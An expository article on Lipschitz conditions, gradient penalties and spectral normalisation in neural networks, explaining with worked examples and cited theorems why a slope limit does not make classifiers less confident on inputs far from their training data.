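# Gradient Penalties, Lipschitz Conditions and Neural Network Confidence Far from Training Data

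## Confidence, Lipschitz constants and gradient penalties

A Lipschitz condition on a neural network limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. A gradient penalty is an extra term in the training objective that pushes the network towards such a limit by penalising steep changes in output. Researchers first used these tools to help networks generalise, to stabilise the training of image generators and to help networks resist small malicious changes to an input. More recently, researchers have also used them to make classifiers report low confidence on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

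### From input to confidence

A classifier takes an input $x$, for instance a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of $K$ classes. All of the network up to its last layer is the feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features. The last part, the output head, turns features into probabilities. In the usual design it first computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

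$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}.$$

Confidence is the highest of these probabilities. It equals $1/K$ when all logits are equal and approaches 1 when one logit is much larger than the others. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 102 and 100. With two classes, confidence therefore depends only on the difference $d$ between the logits and equals $1/(1+e^{-|d|})$. A difference of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a difference of 5 gives 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995.

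People who act on a model's predictions need to know how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a fault in a bearing with 90% confidence. An engineer might replace the part at 90% and order an inspection at 55%. This only works if confidence drops when the model has no basis for its answer, as may happen with an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those in the training data. Networks tend to make large errors on such inputs, and if confidence stays high, the engineer has no warning that the answer is wrong. Confidence that is always low is also a problem, because it leads to needless caution.

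A softmax probability also has to express two kinds of uncertainty. If an image of a 3 resembles an 8, the prediction should be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, and more training data would not settle it. This is aleatoric uncertainty. The prediction for an image of a shoe should also be uncertain, but because the digit classifier was not trained on shoes, which is epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) argue that softmax outputs reliably capture only the aleatoric kind. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a softmax classifier can express "none of these" only by making its logits nearly equal, and ordinary training does not encourage this on inputs outside the training data. For networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), a theorem shows that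 confidence generally approaches 1 as an input moves infinitely far from the training data.

### Slopes, gradients and singular values

A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert \le L\,\lVert u-v\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. The bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. If the inequality must hold over all inputs the constant is global, and if it need only hold near a given point the constant is local.

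For a differentiable function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant on an interval is the largest absolute value of its slope there. The function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3. The function $x^2$ has slope $2x$, so its constant is 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 20 on the interval from 0 to 10. It has no global constant because the slope keeps growing. With several inputs and one output, the gradient replaces the slope. A convex domain is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. On such a domain, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function is the largest length its gradient reaches (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

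A network with several outputs has one gradient per output. These gradients, stacked as rows, form the Jacobian matrix, which describes how a tiny step in the input becomes a step in the output. The singular values of the Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks steps in different directions. For example, the map that sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(3x_1,\,0.5x_2)$ has singular values 3 and 0.5, so a step along the first axis triples in length and a step along the second halves. The map's Lipschitz constant is 3, the larger singular value.

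The smaller value doesn't affect that constant, which would still be 3 if it were zero. A map that sends every input to the same point satisfies every Lipschitz condition. A feature extractor can therefore satisfy a Lipschitz condition and still have feature collapse, in which clearly different inputs end up with nearly the same features.

Luo and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so in practice people use bounds. The most common bound multiplies the constants of the layers, because when one function feeds another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix and a ReLU's is 1, so the bound is the product of the layers' largest singular values. This bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate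 and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Some components have no global constant. For example, standard dot-product attention, the core operation of transformers, can become arbitrarily steep as its inputs grow.

A limit on the slope of the logits also limits the slope of the probabilities, because the softmax adds no steepness. Earlier papers gave its Lipschitz constant as 1, but Luo and colleagues show that the exact value is 1/2. In the two-class case, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the logit difference, and the sigmoid's constant is 1/4.

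### Two penalties and a normalisation

A gradient penalty adds to the training loss a term of the form $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}[R(\hat x)]$. The weight $\lambda$ sets its strength, the points $\hat x$ are the places where the training program computes gradients, and $R$ takes one of two forms around a target size $c$:

$$R_{\text{one-sided}}(\hat x)=\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert-c\bigr)^2,$$

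$$R_{\text{two-sided}}(\hat x)=\bigl(\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert-c\bigr)^2.$$

With a target of 1, both formulas give a penalty of 4 for a gradient of length 3. For a gradient of length 0.2, the one-sided penalty is zero and the two-sided penalty is 0.64, so the two-sided form also discourages flatness. Published versions vary in detail. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-sided form above with $c=1$ and $\lambda=10$, while van Amersfoort and colleagues compare the squared length of the gradient with 1.

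The choice of $f$ matters as much as the choice of formula. It can be a single logit, a sum of class scores or the training loss, and the gradient of one can be small while the gradient of another is large. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the chain rule makes the gradient of the loss one thousandth the size of the gradient of the logit difference. If the logit difference has a slope of 50 at that point, the loss that is being penalized has a slope of only 0.05.

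A program can compute gradients at only finitely many points, so a gradient penalty does not directly constrain the function between them. Suppose the training points are the whole numbers and $f(x)=5(1-\cos 2\pi x)$. The slope is zero at every whole number, so a one-sided penalty there is also zero, but the slope reaches about 31 at $x=1/4$. A network need not behave this badly, since it tends to vary smoothly between nearby points, but the penalty does not rule it out. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, warn for the same reason that the largest gradient found on the training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Gulrajani and colleagues, who considered it intractable to enforce the constraint at every input, sampled points on straight lines between real and generated examples.

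Spectral normalisation works on the weights instead. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide each weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value $\sigma(W)$:

$$W_{\text{SN}}=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}.$$

To save computation, Miyato and colleagues estimate $\sigma(W)$ by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose in turn until the vector settles on the direction that $W$ stretches most. Each normalised layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and with ReLU units between the layers, the product bound for the whole network is also 1. This bound holds at every input, including those far from any example. They prefer normalisation for this reason, because a penalty computed on examples cannot regularise the space outside the real and generated data without some extra heuristic.

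For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues flatten the filter into a matrix before normalising it, so the layer's true Lipschitz constant can differ from the intended value by a factor that depends on stride and padding. Spectral normalisation also rescales the whole matrix, which leaves the ratios between singular values unchanged. Singular values of 3 and 0.5 become 1 and about 0.17, so the layer shrinks inputs even more along the direction it already shrank.

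### What these tools were for

Gradient regularisation is older than deep learning. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted a network to do well on a test set after learning from a training set, and reasoned that small changes to an input pattern should not change the output. They built this into the training objective. In the notation of Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, the classical loss for an input $x$ with label $y$ is

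$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\rVert^2 .$$

The name comes from the need to backpropagate through the result of backpropagation. The target gradient size here is zero, so the method only flattens the loss. Later work penalised derivatives of other parts of the network instead. The short history in *DREG* (2026), a paper on layer-by-layer derivative penalties, includes contractive autoencoders, which penalise an encoder's Jacobian to learn stable representations. Penalising a full Jacobian takes a lot of computation because, as Etmann notes, the sum of its squared entries needs one gradient calculation per output.

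The two-sided penalty was developed for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces synthetic examples and a second, the critic, scores them against real ones. In the Wasserstein variant, the theory requires the critic to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The first implementation enforced this by clipping every weight to a small range, which produced overly simple critics and gradients that exploded or vanished. Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with their penalty and tried 200 randomly chosen architectures. At a middling threshold of image quality, 147 architectures succeeded only with the new method, 42 succeeded with both it and a standard GAN, and none succeeded only with the standard GAN. Gulrajani and colleagues' argument for the two-sided form was specific to this setting, where pulling gradients up to 1 does little harm because an optimal critic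 already has gradients of length 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data. The two-sided form also worked slightly better in early trials, but later studies of Wasserstein GANs favoured the one-sided form.

A Lipschitz constant is most directly useful for guaranteeing resistance to small perturbations. If the difference between two logits is 2 and that difference has a Lipschitz constant of 1, no change to the input shorter than 2 can flip the decision. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this kind of guarantee to a network with two billion parameters. Instead of a penalty, it uses weight matrices that preserve length, which give the network a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the network classifies 57.0% of test images correctly. For 41.2% of test images, the answer is correct and provably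 stays the same under any change of Euclidean length up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

Gradient penalties give no such proof, but they can work well against actual attacks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised the gradient of the loss using only unaltered ImageNet pictures. Their transformer was 51.58% accurate when an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 4/255. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and takes more computation, reached 56.12%, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. The method depended on smooth activation functions and failed on a ReLU network.

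### Measuring uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

To test whether a classifier separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, researchers usually feed it two data sets. A network trained on pictures of clothing, for example, receives new pictures of clothing and also handwritten digits. They then give each input an uncertainty score, which can be as simple as one minus the network's confidence.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, the OOD input scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and an AUROC of 1 means that every OOD input scores higher than every familiar one.

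AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall as a user flags inputs in order, starting with the most uncertain. With OOD inputs as the class to detect, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs flagged so far. In the same example, the first and third flags are correct and the second is false, so precision is 1 at the first OOD input and 2/3 at the second. One common way to compute the area averages these two values and gives 0.83, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. If there were ten familiar inputs at each of the three scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the AUPR would drop to 0.58 because ten false alarms would come before the second detection. AUPR values are therefore comparable only between tests with the same proportion of OOD inputs.

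Calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual version sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.06. Most reported calibration errors are computed on familiar test data, so they don't measure how confident a clothing classifier is when shown digits, for which every possible answer is wrong.

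AUROC and AUPR depend only on the order of the scores. A network that reports 99.9% confidence on every familiar input and 99.0% on every OOD input scores 1 on both, yet a user who looks at its confidence would trust it on everything. A good detection score is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that limiting the slope of a network's output limits its confidence far from the training data.

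## Why a slope limit allows high confidence far away

A slope limit keeps the outputs at nearby inputs close together, but the difference it allows grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs.

### The range that the limit leaves open

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and let $f(x)$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The probability of A is then $\sigma(f(x))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid. Suppose that $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ and equals $m$ at a training point. At any input a distance $d$ from that point, the Lipschitz condition keeps $f$ within $Ld$ of $m$. Because the sigmoid only ever increases, the probability of A lies in the range

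$$\sigma(m-Ld)\ \le\ p_A\ \le\ \sigma(m+Ld).$$

If $m=5$ and $L=1$, confidence at the training point is 0.993. At a distance of 2, the probability of A lies between 0.953 and 0.999. At a distance of 20, it lies between 0.0000003 and 0.99999999999, so the condition allows almost any probability.

The lower end of the range guarantees that small perturbations near the data don't change the decision, which must stay A up to a distance of $m/L$, here 5. It also stops confidence from falling quickly. Any function with this limit has a confidence of at least 0.953 at a distance of 2, even if the model has no basis for classifying the input there. The upper end rises with distance, so the training point never forces confidence elsewhere below the confidence at that point.

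Training points from both classes narrow the range of values $f$ can take in some places. Suppose $f$ is 5 at an example of A and $-5$ at an example of B, 10 units away. With $L=1$, $f$ has to change at the maximum rate between them, so halfway it equals 0 and confidence is 0.5. A slope limit can therefore force a classifier to be unsure between neighbouring examples of different classes. It restricts $f$ very little outside the pair. For example, 20 units past the example of A on the same line, $f$ can take any value from $-15$ to 25.

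With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between any two logits. The Lipschitz constant of that difference is at most $\sqrt2$ times the constant of the whole list of logits.

### Three functions that obey the limit and stay confident

The argument so far shows only that the limit permits high confidence. Simple functions show how easily high confidence arises. Suppose the examples of A are at $x=5$ and the examples of B are at $x=-5$. For inputs with many dimensions, $x$ is the position along one fixed direction.

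The constant function $f(x)=5$ has a slope of zero, so it satisfies any slope limit. It assigns A a confidence of 0.993 for every input, so it gets every example of B wrong. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) use it in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* to warn that a very smooth function can be useless. Training would not normally produce it, since the classification loss would be high.

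The clipped ramp $f(x)=\max(-5,\min(5,x))$ classifies both groups correctly, and its slope never exceeds 1. Its confidence is 0.993 at both $x=5$ and $x=5{,}000$, and is lower only in the gap between the two classes.

The linear function $f(x)=x$ also classifies both groups correctly. Its slope is exactly 1 everywhere, and its confidence tends to 1 as $x$ grows.

| Logit difference | Confidence at $x=5$ | at $x=20$ | at $x=50$ |
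|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Ramp clipped at ±5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Linear, slope 1 | 0.993 | 0.999999998 | almost exactly 1 |
| Linear, slope 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.993 |

The linear example generalizes to curved decision boundaries. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that for any two-class decision rule whose classes are closed sets, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 makes the same decisions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is the distance from the input to the boundary, counted as positive on A's side and negative on B's.

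Suppose the examples of A fill a small disc, the examples of B form a ring around it, and the boundary is a circle of radius 3. An input 23 units from the centre, far outside the ring, is 20 units from the boundary. The signed distance function assigns it to B with a confidence of 0.999999998. Its robustness certificate is also large, because no change shorter than 20 can flip the decision. The certificate grows with distance from the boundary, so it can be largest where there are no data.

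### What a lower limit does

The last row of the table shows what happens if the slope falls tenfold. The linear function now reaches a confidence of 0.993 at $x=50$ instead of $x=5$. In general, a confidence of $c$ requires a logit difference of $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which a linear function of slope $L$ through the origin reaches at a distance of

$$\frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With $L$ ten times smaller, the model therefore reaches the same confidence ten times as far out. Its confidence on the training examples at $x=5$ drops from 0.993 to 0.622. The ranking of inputs by confidence and the AUROC stay the same.

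Engineers already do this kind of rescaling when they use temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by a number $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar data. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this also divides the network's Lipschitz constant by $T$. The certified radius stays the same because the gap between the logits shrinks by the same factor.

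Chiron and colleagues also trained networks under a range of Lipschitz limits. Low limits made the networks underconfident, high limits made them overconfident, and calibration was best at a limit of about 32. When they instead multiplied the logits of a trained network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, calibration error followed a similar curve, but the best multiplier was only about 1.85. They attribute the difference mainly to the lower accuracy of the network with a constant of 1. A limit during training changes what the network learns as well as the scale of its logits. If the true class probabilities change sharply over a short distance, a network with a low limit cannot match that change and will be underconfident there.

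Knowing that a network has a finite Lipschitz constant tells us very little about it. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward network of standard layers has one, except those with attention layers. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing such a network's logits by its constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions. To show how little the limit restricts those decisions, they trained a network with a constant of 1 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with randomly assigned labels. The network reached 99.96% accuracy on those labels.

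### Places that a penalty does not reach

All the functions above satisfy their slope limit at every input, but a gradient penalty computed at sampled points cannot guarantee this. The slope can exceed the limit between training points or outside the range of the data. Suppose $f(x)=x$ between $-6$ and 6, and $f$ has a slope of 100 outside that interval. A one-sided penalty with a target of 1 is zero at the training examples, but the logit difference at $x=7$ is 106. Checking pairs of inputs instead of gradients has the same weakness, as *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) notes for GAN training.

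A penalty can also fail to enforce its target close to the data. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) trained feature extractors with a penalty on pairs of images, each a training image and a slightly noisy copy. A pair added to the loss if the distance between its features was more than 0.032 times the distance between its images. By the end of training, 25% of pairs still exceeded this limit on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 95% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, 2.5 times the target. Khan and colleagues note that the true Lipschitz constant can only be higher than this average.

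Spectral normalisation would rule out the function with the slope of 100, since its bound holds at every input. However, Rosca and colleagues found that using it to impose a Lipschitz constant of 1 severely reduced the accuracy of a small network, while a gradient penalty did not. Spectral normalisation would also leave the clipped ramp and the linear function unchanged, since their slopes are already within the limit everywhere.

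### ReLU networks along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a large family of networks almost always behaves like the linear function far enough from the training data. The family includes networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU units, as long as the last layer, which produces the logits, is linear.

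Such a network is piecewise affine. Once it is fixed which ReLU units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero), every remaining step is a multiplication by a matrix or an addition of a constant, so the logits have the form

$$z(x)=V^{l}x+a^{l}$$

throughout one region $Q_l$ of the input space. The matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. There are only finitely many regions, because finitely many units can be on or off in only finitely many combinations. Each region is also convex, because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each unit.

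The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$, meaning all inputs except a set of zero volume, there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p_k(\alpha x)=1.$$

The proof multiplies $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves the input outwards along a ray from the origin.

1. The ray eventually enters a region and never leaves it. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back, since the region would have to contain the whole segment between the two visits. The ray therefore visits each region at most once, and there are only finitely many of them.

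2. In that last region, the logits are affine functions of $\alpha$. If $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$, the logit of class $k$ exceeds that of class $j$ by $\alpha\,\langle v_k-v_j,\,x\rangle+a_k-a_j$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product.

3. One class almost always has the largest value of $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. If the rows differ, two classes can tie only when $x$ is perpendicular to $v_k-v_j$, and the inputs that satisfy this form a plane of zero volume. Without a tie, the lead of class $k$ over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

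4. The softmax turns this growing lead into certainty. The probability of class $k$ is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of exponentials of minus the leads, and all these exponentials shrink to zero.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it everywhere far out. The clipped ramp, however, violates it. The ramp is a small ReLU network, $f(x)=\max(0,x+5)-\max(0,x-5)-5$, and beyond $x=5$ neither logit depends on the input, so both rows of $V$ are zero. Confidence there still stays at 0.993. Where the rows are identical, the constants $a_k$ determine confidence, and the theorem does not imply that these constants are close to equal.

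The theorem still applies under any finite Lipschitz constant, because the proof relies only on a positive slope along the ray. A Lipschitz condition requires the slope $g$ of the logit difference in the last region to satisfy $g\le L$, but does not require $g=0$. If the constants $a_k$ are equal, two-class confidence reaches 99.9% at a distance of about $6.9/g$ from the origin, which is 6.9 units for $g=1$ and 690 units for $g=0.01$. Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrices by positive numbers, so a normalised ReLU network is still a ReLU network. Temperature scaling also divides the logits by a positive number, so it does not change the limiting confidence.

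A steeper function can be less confident far from the training data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$ centred on the training points $x_i$. All bumps fade with distance, so all logits approach zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Suppose there are two classes, $\gamma=1$, and the absolute differences between the two classes' weights add up to 10. By their formula, confidence is at most 0.51 at any input more than 2.5 units from every training point. The logit difference of this network can have a slope as high as 8.6, whereas the linear function, whose confidence approaches 1, has a slope of only 1.

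Confidence can rise even when only part of an input becomes extreme. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to this case, such as when only the time grows in a model that predicts a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a time. On synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting distribution at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed times.

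The theorem depends on ReLU-type units, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses. The argument fails with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input to a standard mean and spread. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit. Layer normalisation prevents such growth. Batch normalisation does not, because it bounds the logits for the training data but not necessarily for distant inputs.

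Bounded logits can still give high confidence. If the largest possible logit difference is 10, confidence can settle at 0.99995. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) fitted small networks to one-dimensional curves and tested them outside the training range. Ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, whereas networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off, much like the clipped ramp. Levelling off helps to avoid extreme numerical predictions, but a classifier's confidence depends on the level at which its logits settle.

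### Images and other bounded inputs

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to such inputs. How confident the network can become depends instead on how much the logits can change within the permitted range.

For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the greatest possible distance between two inputs is $\sqrt{784}=28$. With $m=5$ and $L=1$, the Lipschitz condition gives no useful bound on confidence at that distance. With a much lower limit of $L=0.1$, the logit difference can fall by at most 2.8 anywhere in the permitted range, from 5 to 2.2. A network that classifies a single image as A with a confidence of 0.993 must then classify every possible image as A with a confidence of at least 0.90, including noise and every example of B, for which confidence in A should be low.

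Hein and colleagues also tested how far an input has to go in practice by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above 1, outside the permitted range. After they moved those values back into range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the network, still received confidence above 95%. Hein and colleagues responded with training methods that enforce low confidence on noise.

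Less contrived inputs gave less extreme results. The MNIST network averaged 0.99 confidence on new digits and 0.65 on pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on house numbers. But when the researchers searched near each noise image for the image that produced the highest confidence, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3, average confidence rounded to 1.000 for all four networks.

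Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, present the best evidence that networks are not generally highly confident on unfamiliar, high-dimensional inputs. They tested image and text models on eight data sets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As unfamiliarity increased, predictions tended to move towards a constant, often close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. They also found that unfamiliar inputs produced smaller features in the later layers, because these features lay partly outside the few directions to which the next layer's weights responded. The network's constant terms then dominated its output.

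This result is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1. The result does show that the infinite limit is a poor guide to how a network treats an ordinary unfamiliar photograph. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images that an attacker had altered, and they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur. Even when it does, confidence can be high. If 95% of the training examples are healthy patients, a network that falls back on class frequencies will call an unfamiliar scan healthy with 0.95 confidence. The drift also appeared in ordinary networks, so it is no evidence for a slope limit.

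### A flat confidence surface

One might hope to recognise an unfamiliar input from the way confidence changes around it. The gradient of an uncertainty score turns out to be a poor signal for this. A common score is predictive entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,$$

which is largest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has a probability of 1. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, studied what happens to this score in a ReLU network when a single input feature grows without limit. As in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the input eventually stays in one region. If the matrix $V$ of that region has no zero entries, the gradient of every class probability shrinks to zero, and predictive entropy settles at a fixed value. If the column of $V$ for the growing feature also has no duplicate entries, the probability of one class tends to 1.

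The linear function $f(x)=x$ shows how this can happen although the logits keep changing. The gradient of its entropy is $-x\,p_A(1-p_A)$, which has a size of 0.033 at $x=5$ and 0.00000004 at $x=20$, while the slope of the logit difference is 1 at both points. Confidence at $x=20$ is 0.999999998, so if the input there belongs to neither class, the classifier is confidently wrong where the entropy surface is almost flat. The gradient of the entropy is also zero at $x=0$, where confidence is 0.5. A small gradient therefore occurs both where the classifier is completely unsure and where it is almost certain, and a penalty that flattens the surface favours neither.

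Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this with two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. Confidence was constant over large areas stretching outwards from the data, except in strips along the decision boundaries, where the gradient stayed large. Moving along one coordinate axis eventually leads out of such a strip, unless the boundary runs parallel to that axis. Their proof does not cover categorical features, and they left open whether it extends to GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models.

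Averaging several networks does not remove the flat areas. Ulmer and Cinà prove under the same kind of condition that the entropy of the averaged prediction also settles at a fixed value. The variance of the class probabilities and the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree, settle too. These fixed values can indicate high uncertainty if the networks favour different classes in that direction. In their experiments, an ensemble trained to be more diverse had less uniform areas of confidence than an ordinary one.

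## The case for smoothness alone: stability and error bounds

Most people who limit a network's slope want predictions that small input changes cannot flip, or a bound on the model's error at a given distance from its training examples. Some also use smoothness to extend a response trained at certain points to nearby inputs. Most do not expect the limit to make the network unsure far from its data.

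### A radius within which the decision cannot change

The size of a robustness guarantee depends on the margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit. If the list of logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the difference between any two has a constant of at most $\sqrt2\,L$, so a margin of $M$ protects the decision within a radius of

$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

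Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation to certify large networks with little computation, and trained networks to have larger certified areas. The factor $\sqrt2$ applies to Euclidean distance, but Luo and colleagues also state the result for other distance measures. For example, if distance means the largest change to any single number, the factor is 2, because one logit can fall by the full amount while another rises by it.

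A large margin is no evidence of a large radius, because rescaling all the logits, as temperature scaling does, changes the margin but not the radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-limited one and still lose it over a shorter distance. A low Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a large radius either. If training ignores the margin, a network with a constant of 1 can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero, so the training loss also has to reward large margins.

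The radius can be larger if each pair of classes has its own constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) divides each logit difference by the Lipschitz constant of that difference and takes the smallest result. Suppose the predicted class leads the second class by 2 and the third by 5, and these differences have Lipschitz constants of 1 and 4. The results are 2 and 1.25, so the third class limits the radius to 1.25, even though it is further behind.

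These certificates guarantee only that the decision stays the same, so a wrong decision with a radius of 2 stays wrong for every change to the input shorter than 2. Confidence can still vary a great deal inside the radius, and with two classes it may fall to almost 0.5 at the edge.

### An error bound that widens with distance

A slope limit can also say something about correctness, if the true function has a slope limit as well. Let $g$ be the true function, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $A$, and let $f$ be the model, with a constant of at most $B$. Let $t$ be the training point nearest to an input $x$, at a distance $d$, and let $e$ be the size of the model's error at $t$. The error at $x$ cannot exceed the sum of three changes: from $g(x)$ to $g(t)$, from $g(t)$ to $f(t)$, and from $f(t)$ to $f(x)$. Therefore

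$$|g(x)-f(x)|\le |g(x)-g(t)|+|g(t)-f(t)|+|f(t)-f(x)|\le e+(A+B)\,d.$$

Suppose a model predicts air temperature on a mountainside from height. The true temperature changes by at most 1 °C per 100 metres and the prediction by at most 0.8 °C, so the error changes by at most 1.8 °C. At a weather station, the thermometer reads 14.0 °C and the model predicts 14.5 °C, so $e=0.5$. At 300 metres above the station, the error is at most $0.5+1.8\times3=5.9$ °C. At 3,000 metres above it, the bound is 54.5 °C, which correctly reflects that the station gives almost no information about the temperature there.

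The inequality holds for every training point, so a user can compute the bound from each one and keep the smallest. This helps if the model has a large error at the nearest station and a small one at the next nearest. If thermometers can be wrong by up to 0.2 °C, the user adds 0.2 °C to the bound.

The constant $A$ is a property of the mountain, and the user has to assume its value. Two readings can disprove a proposed value if they differ by more than it allows, but no finite number of readings can confirm it, because the temperature could change faster between them, for example where cold air is trapped in a valley.

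Limiting the model's slope contributes less than the formula suggests. The true temperature at the higher place is within 3 °C of the station's 14.0 °C, so it is between 11 and 17 °C. If the user sees that the model predicts 12.5 °C there, they know it is wrong by at most 4.5 °C. This bound is tighter than 5.9 °C and does not depend on $B$. Limiting $B$ does keep predictions from straying far from nearby measurements, and it lets an engineer state the bound before seeing any particular prediction.

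The bound also doesn't help users unless someone reports it next to the softmax probability or replaces that probability. Suppose a classifier assigns one class a probability of 0.95 at two points, three and ten units from the nearest training point. Its error at that training point is 0.02, and $A+B$ is 0.1 per unit of distance. At three units the bound is 0.32, so the true probability could be as low as 0.63. At ten units the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The softmax can return 0.95 at both points because a slope limit does not lower confidence, as the clipped ramp showed.

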